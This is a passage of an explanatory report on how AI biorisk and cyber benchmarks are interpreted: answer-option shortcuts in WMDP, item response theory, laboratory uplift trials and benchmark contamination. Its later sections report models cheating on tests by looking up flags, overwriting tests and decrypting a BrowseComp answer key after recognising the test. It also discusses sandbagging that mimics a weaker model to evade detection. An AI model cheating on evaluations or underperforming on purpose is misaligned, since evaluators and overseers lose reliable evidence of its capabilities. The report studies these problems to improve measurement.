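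To find out how much models benefit from such cues, O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models only the four answer options, without the question, and asked them to pick the right one. Random guessing would score 25 percent, but the models scored 54.67, 51.38 and 50.12 percent. The best of them, Llama 3.3, had not simply memorised WMDP, because its reported training data end in December 2023, three months before the benchmark appeared.

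All three models correctly answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.8 percent. If each model's correct answers had fallen on questions at random, all three would have been right on only about 14 percent (0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012). Something in the answer options for those questions therefore led several models to the same answer.

O'Brien and colleagues then compared scores on the 405 questions with scores on the remaining 868. A fairly small model they trained themselves got 73.33 percent of the first group right and 43.20 percent of the second. The difference is not visible in its overall score of 52.79 percent. They also trained another version after filtering documents on hazardous biology out of its training data. This version scored 39.91 percent overall, well above chance, and 34.68 percent on the 868 questions.

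An earlier audit used a different method and found the same kind of problem on a smaller scale. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option was correct in 42 percent of WMDP's biology questions, and that options such as "All of the above" were correct most of the time. The researchers also gave each question to a small Google model, gemma-2b-it, with the options in all 24 possible orders. The model answered 172 questions correctly in every order. When the researchers removed the question text, it still did so for 39 of those 172, or 23 percent.

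A model may be using real knowledge when it answers a question from the options alone, so these figures do not mean that half of a WMDP score is worthless. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example with four options: a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow trick. Or it might infer that the missing question was probably about recycling, and pick the can because it knows what can be recycled. *BenchMarker* therefore counts a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options but cannot reconstruct the question.

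The same applies to some of the 405 WMDP questions. One asks what a viral enzyme does, and only the correct option describes the enzyme accurately. A model that knew basic virology could choose it without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues' method removes such questions along with the defective ones, so the 31.8 percent is better read as an upper estimate of the share of questions that all three models answered through shallow cues. Still, a model with very little of the relevant knowledge can score 40 or 50 percent on WMDP, so evaluators who want reassurance from a low score should look for one close to 25 percent or use the 868 harder questions.

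### Why easy questions stop being informative

Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, gives a more exact account of saturation. It places test-takers and questions on the same scale. A test-taker has an ability, θ, and a question has a difficulty, *b*. The question also has a discrimination, *a*, which describes how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes the difficulty. In the two-parameter version of the theory, that chance is

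P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, P is one half. The amount an answer contributes to the estimate of ability, called the item information, is *a*²P(1 − P). It is greatest when P is one half, because the outcome is then hardest to predict. If a model is almost certain to answer correctly, a correct answer adds almost nothing to the estimate.

The table compares an easy question (*b* = 0) with a hard one (*b* = 3), both with a discrimination of 1.5. The difficulty scale is arbitrary, but statisticians often set 0 at the average test-taker's ability and 1 at one standard deviation above it.

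| Ability θ | Easy question: chance of success | Easy question: information | Hard question: chance of success | Hard question: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.34 | 5% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.10 | 18% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.02 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 82% | 0.34 |

The information from the easy question falls from about 0.56 for a model with an ability of 0 to about 0.02 for a model with an ability of 3. Evaluators would need about 23 such questions to learn as much about the second model as they learn about the first from one. Two models with abilities of 3 and 4 would average 98.9 and 99.8 correct answers on 100 easy questions, a gap too small to distinguish from random variation. On 100 hard questions, they would average 50 and 82.

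Guessing makes matters worse. With four options, even a model that knows nothing is right a quarter of the time, so the theory adds a floor, *c*, and the chance of success becomes

P = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

When a question's difficulty matches the model's ability, a guessing floor of 25 percent reduces the information the question gives about that ability from 0.56 to 0.34. If the wording of the options raises the floor to 50 percent, as audits suggest it might for some models on WMDP, the information falls to 0.19. The proportional loss is greatest when the question is much too hard for the model. With a model ability of 1 and a question difficulty of 3, a 25 percent floor cuts the information from 0.10 to about 0.01, because most of the model's correct answers are lucky guesses. VCT's format largely avoids this problem, since a guesser seldom picks exactly the right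 set of statements.

Errors in the answer key may also keep the highest achievable score below 100 percent. If 5 percent of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that knows everything will score about 95 percent, so the test may already be effectively saturated when models score in the low nineties.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied this theory to the answers of 192 AI models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly test how models behave, such as whether they refuse harmful requests, rather than what they know about biology. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions, chosen one at a time to suit the model, were enough to estimate the full score, which reduced the amount of testing by 97 to 99 percent.

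Ellison, Lee and colleagues applied item response theory to biology benchmarks in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, published by the research institute RAND in August 2026, to learn what benchmark data can show about new AI capabilities. They conclude that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but that a set of tasks at the frontier still separates models. Recent gains have been concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

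The table above shows how both halves of that finding can be true at once, and why an average score can hide the second. Suppose a benchmark has 90 of the easy questions and 10 of the hard ones. If a model's ability rises from 3 to 4, its total score rises from 94 to 98 percent, which looks like a minor gain on a nearly saturated test. But its success rate on the hard questions rises from 50 to 82 percent, and if those are the questions that matter for risk, the most important change is hard to see in the total. Developers who report only a total for a mostly saturated benchmark therefore leave out the most useful part, which is the results on the hard questions.

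Item response theory can't establish that the hard questions matter for risk. Under the theory, a question is difficult if models tend to get it wrong, whatever the reason. It might require judgement that a weapon-maker would need, but it might also be obscure, badly worded or wrongly marked. Ellison and colleagues combined the statistics with a taxonomy for interpreting the tasks, but the link they draw between difficulty and danger is still theoretical and needs to be tested against evidence from outside the benchmark.

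### What a saturated test is still good for

There is a case for continuing to run tests that the best models have mastered. Information, in the technical sense, is about how well a test distinguishes between test-takers, but a test can also show what each of them knows. A student who gets full marks in arithmetic can do arithmetic, even if the whole class does too. Similarly, a near-perfect score on a sound test still shows that the model has the knowledge tested. If the score doesn't depend on cues or leaked answers, evaluators can stop arguing about whether a lack of that knowledge will hold a malicious user back.

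The test also remains informative about weaker models. The easy question in the table gives little information about a model with an ability of 3 but a lot about one with an ability of 0. Many models in use are small, and some developers try to remove hazardous knowledge from the models they release. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP to measure whether filtering the training data had removed such knowledge, long after the leading models had passed the test.

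Easy questions can also expose a model that underperforms on purpose, or sandbags. A model with an ability of 3 should miss about one in 100 easy questions. If it misses ten in 100, the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in a million, and evaluators should suspect a technical fault or deliberate failure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that item response theory can detect naive sandbagging. A less naive model that consistently imitated a weaker one, failing the hardest questions first, would produce an ordinary pattern of answers.

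None of these uses makes a saturated test good at tracking danger among the leading models. SecureBio runs a public dashboard of its biology scores, covering nine companies and more than a dozen measures, and one of its stated aims is to detect when a test saturates. The dashboard also combines results into a single index, which is sensible if results on the harder tests still change it. In a December talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio's Bryce Cai (2025) said that many biology tests were already "pretty much saturated". He also acknowledged that VCT covers only single exchanges, a limit it would have at any score. A person in a laboratory would ask a follow-up question, try the advice, and come back with a new problem.

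A perfect score on any of these tests would not persuade sceptics about AI and bioweapons. Ho and Berg discuss two of their objections. The first is that making a virus requires manual skill. Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate this, because virologists do not single out manual skill as a much bigger obstacle than the others, and because much tacit knowledge is not manual. Better scores on VCT should therefore still be some evidence of danger. The second objection is that making a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, though quite a few people already have access to one.

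Ho and Berg conclude that the tests show such risks are plausible but don't provide strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make a weapon. They largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to take precautions on that basis. Better scores since then have not provided that evidence. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) motivated their own experiment with human participants by noting that models do increasingly well on biology benchmarks, but it remains unclear whether they make novices more capable.

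## Do test scores predict what people can do with a model's help?

Researchers can measure a model's uplift by giving the model to some people but not others and setting both groups the same task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends expressing uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. If 30 percent succeed with the model and 10 percent without it, the ratio is 3. If some people succeed with it and nobody does without it, the ratio is infinite, and the result needs the most scrutiny because the model has enabled something those people could not otherwise do.

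### Why the comparison group needs the internet

The ratio depends heavily on what people without the model may use. If they have no resources at all, almost any model would look dangerous, even one that only repeated public knowledge. The comparison group therefore needs the resources a malicious person would already have, such as search engines, scientific papers, instructional videos and forums.

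*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the first studies and found that one had no comparison group. In that 2023 study, students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack, and the researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But they could not tell how much of the same information the students would have found with a search engine.

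Two studies in 2024 added a comparison group that used only the internet. RAND randomly assigned 45 people with varied expertise to plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a model, then scored the plans. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people, half biologists with doctorates and half undergraduates. Neither study found statistically significant uplift. Both studies covered information and planning rather than laboratory work, and the models are now long out of date. But later researchers kept the internet-only group.

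*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends testing the model alone as well as testing people who use it. If the model does as well alone as people do with its help, those people may just be passing on its answers.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields.

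The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do.

Together, the five tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants worked with harmless materials, including a virus that does not cause disease. Each task came with a goal but no instructions. Participants had to work out a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment without help from staff. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

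| Task | Successes, internet only (76 people) | Successes, with models (77 people) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 59 | 63 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 42 | 53 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 | 12 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the harmless virus | 9 | 14 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
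| Core sequence (cells, DNA and virus) | 5 | 4 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The counts for individual tasks follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published. Their main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five with only the internet (6.6 percent).

The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The strongest evidence of a benefit was in growing cells, where people with models succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent of those with models and 63 percent of those without succeeded at growing cells, a statistically significant difference by the usual standard. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers tested several tasks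 without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and because the analysis leaves out everyone who dropped out.

Few people finished the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also pooled all five in a statistical model, an analysis they added after the fact. The model uses results on each task to inform the estimates for the others, and it allows for differences in participants' skill. They estimate that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 percent probability that the true multiplier is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval), and an 85.5 percent probability that the AI models help at all.

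The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, such as starting the task, requesting materials and requesting the correct ones. At 21 of those steps, the model group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group. But the steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so a small lead at the start can persist to the end. An analysis that accounts for the order of the steps puts the probability that models helped people get further at between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

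### What nine completions can show

The main result is too uncertain to show that models do not help. Only nine people completed the core sequence, and the interval around the ratio of 0.79 includes the possibilities that models cut the success rate by about three quarters and that they more than doubled it. If four more people in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.6 in the models' favour.

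Hong and colleagues had expected far more completions. They planned the trial assuming that 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group would succeed, or about 14 and 31 people. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent, overestimating both how many novices would succeed without a model and how much models would help. The researchers calculated that, with so few completions, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if models doubled the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance if they tripled them.

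The likelihood ratio is therefore small. Given that nine of the 153 people finished, a split of four and five is about 2.4 times as probable if models make no difference as it is if they double the odds of success. Someone who began by thinking these were the only two possibilities, and equally likely, should now give "no difference" a probability of about 70 percent. The result is stronger evidence against larger effects, because the split is about six times as probable if models make no difference as it is if they triple the odds.

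How reassuring this result is depends on how large an effect would be worrying. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* advises researchers to decide that in advance, giving a fivefold increase as an example, and to recruit enough people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it. It also advises against treating a non-significant difference as evidence of safety unless researchers can show that the effect lies within limits they set beforehand. A fivefold increase over the internet group's success rate would have meant about 25 completions in the model group. The trial is good evidence against an effect that large, for these people and these models. It cannot exclude a doubling, which might matter if many people were trying or if a single success could cause enormous harm.

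The trial was easier than a real project in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to acquire anything, and worked on separate tasks, so nobody had to carry one product through the whole process. The trial may also have hidden uplift, because participants had only eight weeks, could not study between sessions or ask other people for help, and had little practice in using models for this kind of work. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

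### The same generation of models on written tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran their experiment with models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They tested 57 people on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered the written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding and design tasks, each under just one of those conditions.

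Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. At 5 percent accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18 percent, so accuracy rose to about three and a half times its original level. The two measures differ more when success is common. A rise from 50 to 80 percent has an odds ratio of 4 but means only 1.6 times as many successes.

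People with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The table shows two of the largest gains on written questions, the largest gain on a coding task, and the one set where models did not help.

| Task set | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 16.7% | 77.8% |
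| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Models also helped with a second coding task from the same benchmark, but nobody in either group scored on a third. People with models averaged 25.3 percent on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 42.2 percent on LAB-Bench and 27.8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test. People without models did worse on all three, and also on World Class Biology, the test of rare expert knowledge.

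Zhang and colleagues' results on Long-Form Virology, an expert-level design exercise, show why a comparison group matters. Novices with models scored 53 percent and people without models scored 58 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without the second group, the novices' score would have looked alarming. Both groups had received the published paper on which the exercise was based. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had less to contribute because participants had to read the right literature but not find it.

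If they are right, much of a model's uplift on other tasks may come from finding and explaining public information, and someone who already has the key document may gain little. A single exercise with 15 participants cannot establish that. The instructions also accidentally left out something the grading required, so the researchers dropped three of the ten criteria for one part.

The comparison with experts needs some caution too. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, including the Virology Capabilities Test (27.7 to 22.2 percent). But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices could spend up to an hour and a half on the same test. The experts scored higher on the fourth, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with 32.5 percent.

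The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2 percent alone, nearly twice as much as people with help from models. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5 percent. A novice who had pasted in each question and copied the best model's answer would, on average, have done much better than the participants did. But on the pathogen test, people with models matched the average model, and on Humanity's Last Exam they beat the best one, although some participants had found those questions posted online. So even on the same questions, a model's own score did not show how well people would do with its help.

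### Why the help did not carry over to the laboratory

Help from a model multiplied accuracy by about 3.5 on written tasks, but the laboratory trial's pooled estimate is 1.42, and even the upper end of its interval is 2.62. The comparison is rough because the two trials differed in their participants, tasks and scoring. But the models were largely the same, so a difference between models is unlikely to explain the gap.

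The laboratory trial gives mixed support to the obvious explanation, that a chatbot cannot teach manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits the explanation, but the results by task do not fit it well. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard for beginners, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge cells by eye from a mentor. Yet 55 percent of people with only the internet succeeded, and the evidence that models helped was strongest for this task.

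Models helped least with assembling DNA, although much of that task can be done at a computer. Participants had to choose the right fragments and reagents and check genetic sequences, and the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

This is the closest available check of a biology benchmark against the activity it is supposed to represent. Hong and colleagues had selected the models partly for their scores on LAB-Bench's questions about assembling DNA (cloning), on which the best models had beaten human experts. In the laboratory, assembling DNA was the only one of the five tasks on which people with models succeeded less often than people without them. The interval is wide enough that the models may have helped somewhat, but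 the benchmark scores gave no reason to expect the weakest result on this task.

Part of the reason may be that experts write the benchmark questions. They have already identified the problem and supplied the relevant details in technical language, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. Participants in the written trial were also given their questions, which may be why models helped them more. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices in the laboratory may not have known how to get the best from the models. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone may not have been enough.

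Completing the core sequence required success at every stage, whereas each correct answer on a written test adds to the score. Only 26 of the 153 participants assembled the DNA. Better results in growing cells could therefore hardly affect the main outcome, because most people who benefited failed at a different task.

The trial's modest result may not apply to later models. If the main obstacle is that models get sequences wrong, a model that gets them right could raise the completion rate abruptly, even if its scores on most benchmarks rose only a little. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools built for biology already make fewer of these errors.

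### Can a cheap test stand in for a trial?

Righetti later became one of the laboratory trial's two senior authors, but the trial fell short of the decisive one he had proposed in 2024. Even after a clear success, critics could have objected that participants had a stocked laboratory and did not have to complete an entire project. A trial without those advantages would be more convincing, but also more expensive, slower and harder to run safely.

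Trials can also fall behind new models. OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks into the eight-week trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the last session. Keeping a comparison group away from AI is also becoming harder. The researchers blocked AI tools on the laboratory's devices and network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI.

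For these reasons, SecureBio does not expect trials to replace tests. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest:

1. theoretical arguments, such as reasoning from why past attempts to make biological weapons failed;
2. tests of models on a computer, from multiple-choice questions to long simulated projects;
3. trials of what people achieve in real laboratories;
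4. actual attacks or near misses involving AI.

Nobody wants to wait for evidence from a real attack, and even an attack might not settle the question, because investigators would have to show that the attacker could not have succeeded without AI. In practice, researchers choose between tests and trials. According to SecureBio, developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. A trial with enough participants costs millions. Researchers might repeat one every year, but not for every model. SecureBio compares tests to the laboratory experiments that come before clinical trials of a drug. It develops such tests, so it has an interest in the argument, but it is frank about their weaknesses and admits that the link between test scores and potential harm is poorly understood.

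Peppin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological weapons. Central to their critique was the argument that access to information is only an early stage of an attack, and that no study had connected better information to success at the practical stages that follow. They asked researchers to analyse all the stages, and to pay more attention to AI systems designed specifically for biology than to general-purpose models.

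The two trials of 2026 weaken one part of this critique and support another. Peppin and colleagues inferred from the early studies that models did not meaningfully increase people's ability to plan an attack, compared with the internet. But those studies had found only no statistically significant difference, which, as with the nine completions, does not show that there was no effect. Zhang and colleagues have since found a large effect on written tasks. The argument about later stages is better supported. Hong and colleagues tested some of the practical work in the middle of the chain and found a much smaller and less certain benefit than the written results would suggest.

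SecureBio replies that people who dismiss tests altogether are demanding a quality of evidence that nobody can produce as fast as companies release models. It proposes using a few trials to find out which cheap tests predict uplift. It calls such tests "correlates of uplift", after the "correlates of protection" in vaccine research, which are easily measured immune responses that help estimate how well a vaccine will work. Researchers would examine records of how trial participants used the models, identify where a model's advice helped or misled them, and look for test questions that reveal the same strengths and weaknesses. They could then put those questions to each new model.

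*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives a statistical version of the idea. Researchers would fit an equation of the form

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where U is the uplift that a trial has measured, each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight showing how much that benchmark contributes to the prediction. For a new model, they would enter its benchmark scores and calculate the expected uplift. They would run another trial only as an occasional check, or when the prediction exceeded a limit set in advance.

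Estimating the weights requires at least as many trials as there are benchmarks in the equation, and preferably far more. So far there has been one large laboratory trial. Its participants could switch freely between three companies' models, so it provides only a single value of U for all of them together. Even with more trials, an equation fitted to weaker models could fail for stronger ones. SecureBio notes that a model's practical usefulness can jump once it passes some threshold, as happened with coding, and that it may be impossible to predict where such thresholds lie in biology.

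Examining the records is more feasible. Researchers could give newer models the questions about DNA sequences that the models in the trial answered wrongly. Correct answers would show that one known obstacle had become smaller, but not how many of the participants would then have finished, because some might have asked worse questions, misread a correct answer or failed at the next stage. GPT-5.5 has since outscored o3, one of the models in the trial, on the Virology Capabilities Test. But without at least one more trial, nobody can say how many more novices, if any, that improvement would help complete the core sequence.

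## How much do findable answers distort a score?

In Zhang and colleagues' trial, some participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam posted online. AI models can also find such questions, or may have read the answers during training. Estimates of how much this inflates their scores range from a quarter of a percentage point to about 15 points, depending on the test, the tools the model has, and how evaluators treat the affected runs.

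### Before the test or during it

Training contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. Developers train models on text from much of the public internet, so a published test can end up in that data by accident. Solution contamination occurs during the test, when a model gets the answer from a source that would not be available in the situation the test imitates. CAISI gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs from the history of open-source software. Later versions of the software already contain the fixes, so a model with internet access can download one and copy the fix, which would not be possible with a new bug.

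A model cannot have memorised the answers to a test written after its training ended, but with a search tool it can still find answers posted online since then. Models can also find answers in the test's own files. CAISI discovered that a configuration file in one of its tests accidentally contained a solution, and that models had found it.

The age of a benchmark's content matters, not the date the benchmark was published. NYU CTF Bench came out in 2024, but its capture-the-flag challenges come from competitions held between 2017 and 2023, and many of the solutions were already public. Even a test written after this year's models were released will predate next year's.

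Exposure to a question during training does not always raise a model's score. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) searched web pages that developers might have used for training and found between 1 and 47 percent of the questions from each of six multiple-choice benchmarks. Models generally scored significantly higher on the questions that were found in two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, but there was little difference on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Exposure may not help if the model does not retain the question or could have answered it anyway.

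In *JudgeAgent* (2025), researchers deliberately contaminated several models by training them on a test's questions, then tested them on those questions and on new ones that extended the originals. Scores rose notably on the original questions but much less on the extended ones, so the models had mostly learned the answers to the original questions rather than the subject.

### Look-ups on Cybench

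Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's training data, but an evaluator who keeps a transcript of everything a model did during a test can see when it looked something up. Most of the evidence for cyber tests is about Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions.

The flags and walkthroughs that models looked up in CAISI's past tests were for Cybench. In late 2025, CAISI reported four runs in which a model solved the task this way, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Hamin and Edelman put the share at 0.3 percent of the Cybench transcripts, which they describe as a lower bound. That share implies a total of roughly 1,100 to 1,600 transcripts.

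*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2026 audit that found a higher share of cheating. *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) examined 464 successful Cybench runs and found 16 in which the model had searched for public write-ups or overwritten tests. Kouremetis and colleagues then ran 22 models on 23 of the Cybench challenges and found signs of cheating in 78 of 210 successful runs.

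| Audit | Cases | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 4 | All runs, successful or not | 0.3% |
| Stein and colleagues | 16 | 464 successful runs | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 78 | 210 successful runs | 37.1% |

These figures do not show that look-ups became a hundred times more common within a year. CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, including failed ones, and many of those runs came from older models that never found a solution online. CAISI's models could reach the internet only through general programming tools, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues provided a search tool. They also defined look-ups more broadly, counting any run in which the model searched for the name of the challenge or competition, even if it never opened a solution, or looked for the flag in the test's own files.

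Kouremetis and colleagues compared three sets of instructions in their main experiment. With no rule against look-ups, 21 of the 22 models tried to cheat at least once, and models tried in 33 percent of all runs. The models passed 41.5 percent of the runs (210 of 506), but only 26.1 percent (132) without any sign of cheating. GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges, only two of them without any sign of cheating, and the researchers describe its score as inflated fivefold.

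Their own results suggest that this overstates the distortion. When briefly instructed to solve the challenges legitimately and not search for solutions, GPT-5.4 solved nine cleanly. With the same instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean solutions to 20. Many of the look-ups were therefore shortcuts to answers the models could have worked out. Across all models, clean solutions rose to 36.0 percent of runs. If that better reflects what the models can do unaided, the original pass rate was about 5 points too high rather than 15.

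That estimate is rough because each model attempted each challenge only once under each set of instructions. Kouremetis and colleagues calculate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four challenges out of 23 by chance. Since the challenges date from 2022 to 2024, some clean solutions may also have drawn on write-ups in the model's training data, which a transcript would not necessarily show.

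### Old challenges and live competitions

To look for training contamination, researchers can compare old challenges with new ones whose solutions nobody has published. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered AI agents in five live hacking competitions in 2025. They used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now old models, and ran each in two agent programs. The agents had three attempts at each challenge, with a budget of about $3 per attempt.

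Six combinations of model and agent program solved an average of 14.4 percent of 180 archived challenges from NYU CTF Bench and 6.3 percent of the live ones. All six did better on the archived challenges. If there were 176 live challenges, as the published percentages suggest, each combination solved only 9 to 17 of them.

The live challenges may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues compared the weights that CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, assigns to each event, and found the two sets broadly comparable. But each weight applies to a whole competition, so it is only a rough guide to how hard individual challenges are. Lee and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, which suggests archived challenges may still be useful for comparing models even if they exaggerate what each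 one can do.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues told two of the models not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information" about the archived challenges. Successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The researchers attribute much of the fall to contamination, but the instruction could also have discouraged the models from using general knowledge of hacking, which the test is meant to reward.

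Their evidence on look-ups is stronger. When they gave one agent program a web search tool, its success rate on the archived challenges rose from 12.59 to 24.07 percent, or from 68 to 130 successes out of 540 (three models on 180 challenges each). The transcripts contained 71 attempts to use a published solution. The agent copied the flag in 63 of them and used a write-up in the other 8. In one case, it installed a software package from the benchmark that contained all the flags.

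If all 71 attempts led to successes on separate challenges, the agent would have solved 59 of the remaining 469 challenges, or 12.6 percent, the same rate as without web search. On that assumption, search helped only by supplying answers. Searching is acceptable in itself, since human competitors also look up techniques, and Lee and colleagues had set up the agent to begin every challenge with a search.

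### Answers found while searching for facts

Look-ups also affect question-and-answer tests that let models search the web. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), a study of such tests by researchers at the company Scale AI, found that models located the answer labels online for about 3 percent of questions, according to Kouremetis and colleagues. CAISI's *Background* reports that blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15 percent.

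If models find the answers to 3 percent of the questions, removing those answers can lower the total score by at most 3 points. A 15-point fall on those questions alone would lower the total by less than half a point. If performance fell by 15 percent on the whole test, most of the fall must have come from something else, such as the loss of legitimate material on the blocked site.

A model can also get partial help. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leak. Search results may reveal only which benchmark a question comes from. They may lead to the article the question was based on, which narrows the search considerably. Or they may contain both the question and its answer, so the model only has to copy it. An audit that looks only for copied answers misses help from the source article.

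The best-known case comes from BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 web research problems. Anthropic gave it to Claude Opus 4.6, running several copies of the model together, and found 11 problems on which the model had reached the answer in an unintended way. Most of the leaks came from public sources such as papers and blog posts, according to a summary of the company's account, *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*. But in two cases, the model inferred that it might be taking a test, identified BrowseComp, and found and decrypted the answer key. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that the model used the same research ability that the benchmark measures to do this.

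The effect on the score was small. Anthropic blocked the leaked pages and reran the 11 problems. The model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. For a single copy of the model, an improved check found three unintended solutions that the first check had missed. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. Each correction removed three correct answers out of 1,266. How far the model's behaviour distorted the score is therefore a separate question from how worrying that behaviour is.

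### Attempts and successes

In July 2026 AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of how often five models tried to cheat on its cyber tests. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. This includes searching for solutions online, but also attacking systems other than the target and probing the test software for the answer.

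The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the number of runs as 475 per model. The rates, which The Decoder also reported, were:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 runs) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are rates of attempts to cheat, so they do not mean that 8 to 14 percent of AISI's reported successes were false. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in the results it reports. It calls the rates lower bounds because the AI monitor that searched the transcripts may have missed some attempts.

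If the runs were independent, a rate of 14.1 percent from 475 runs would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain and the three OpenAI models may not differ.

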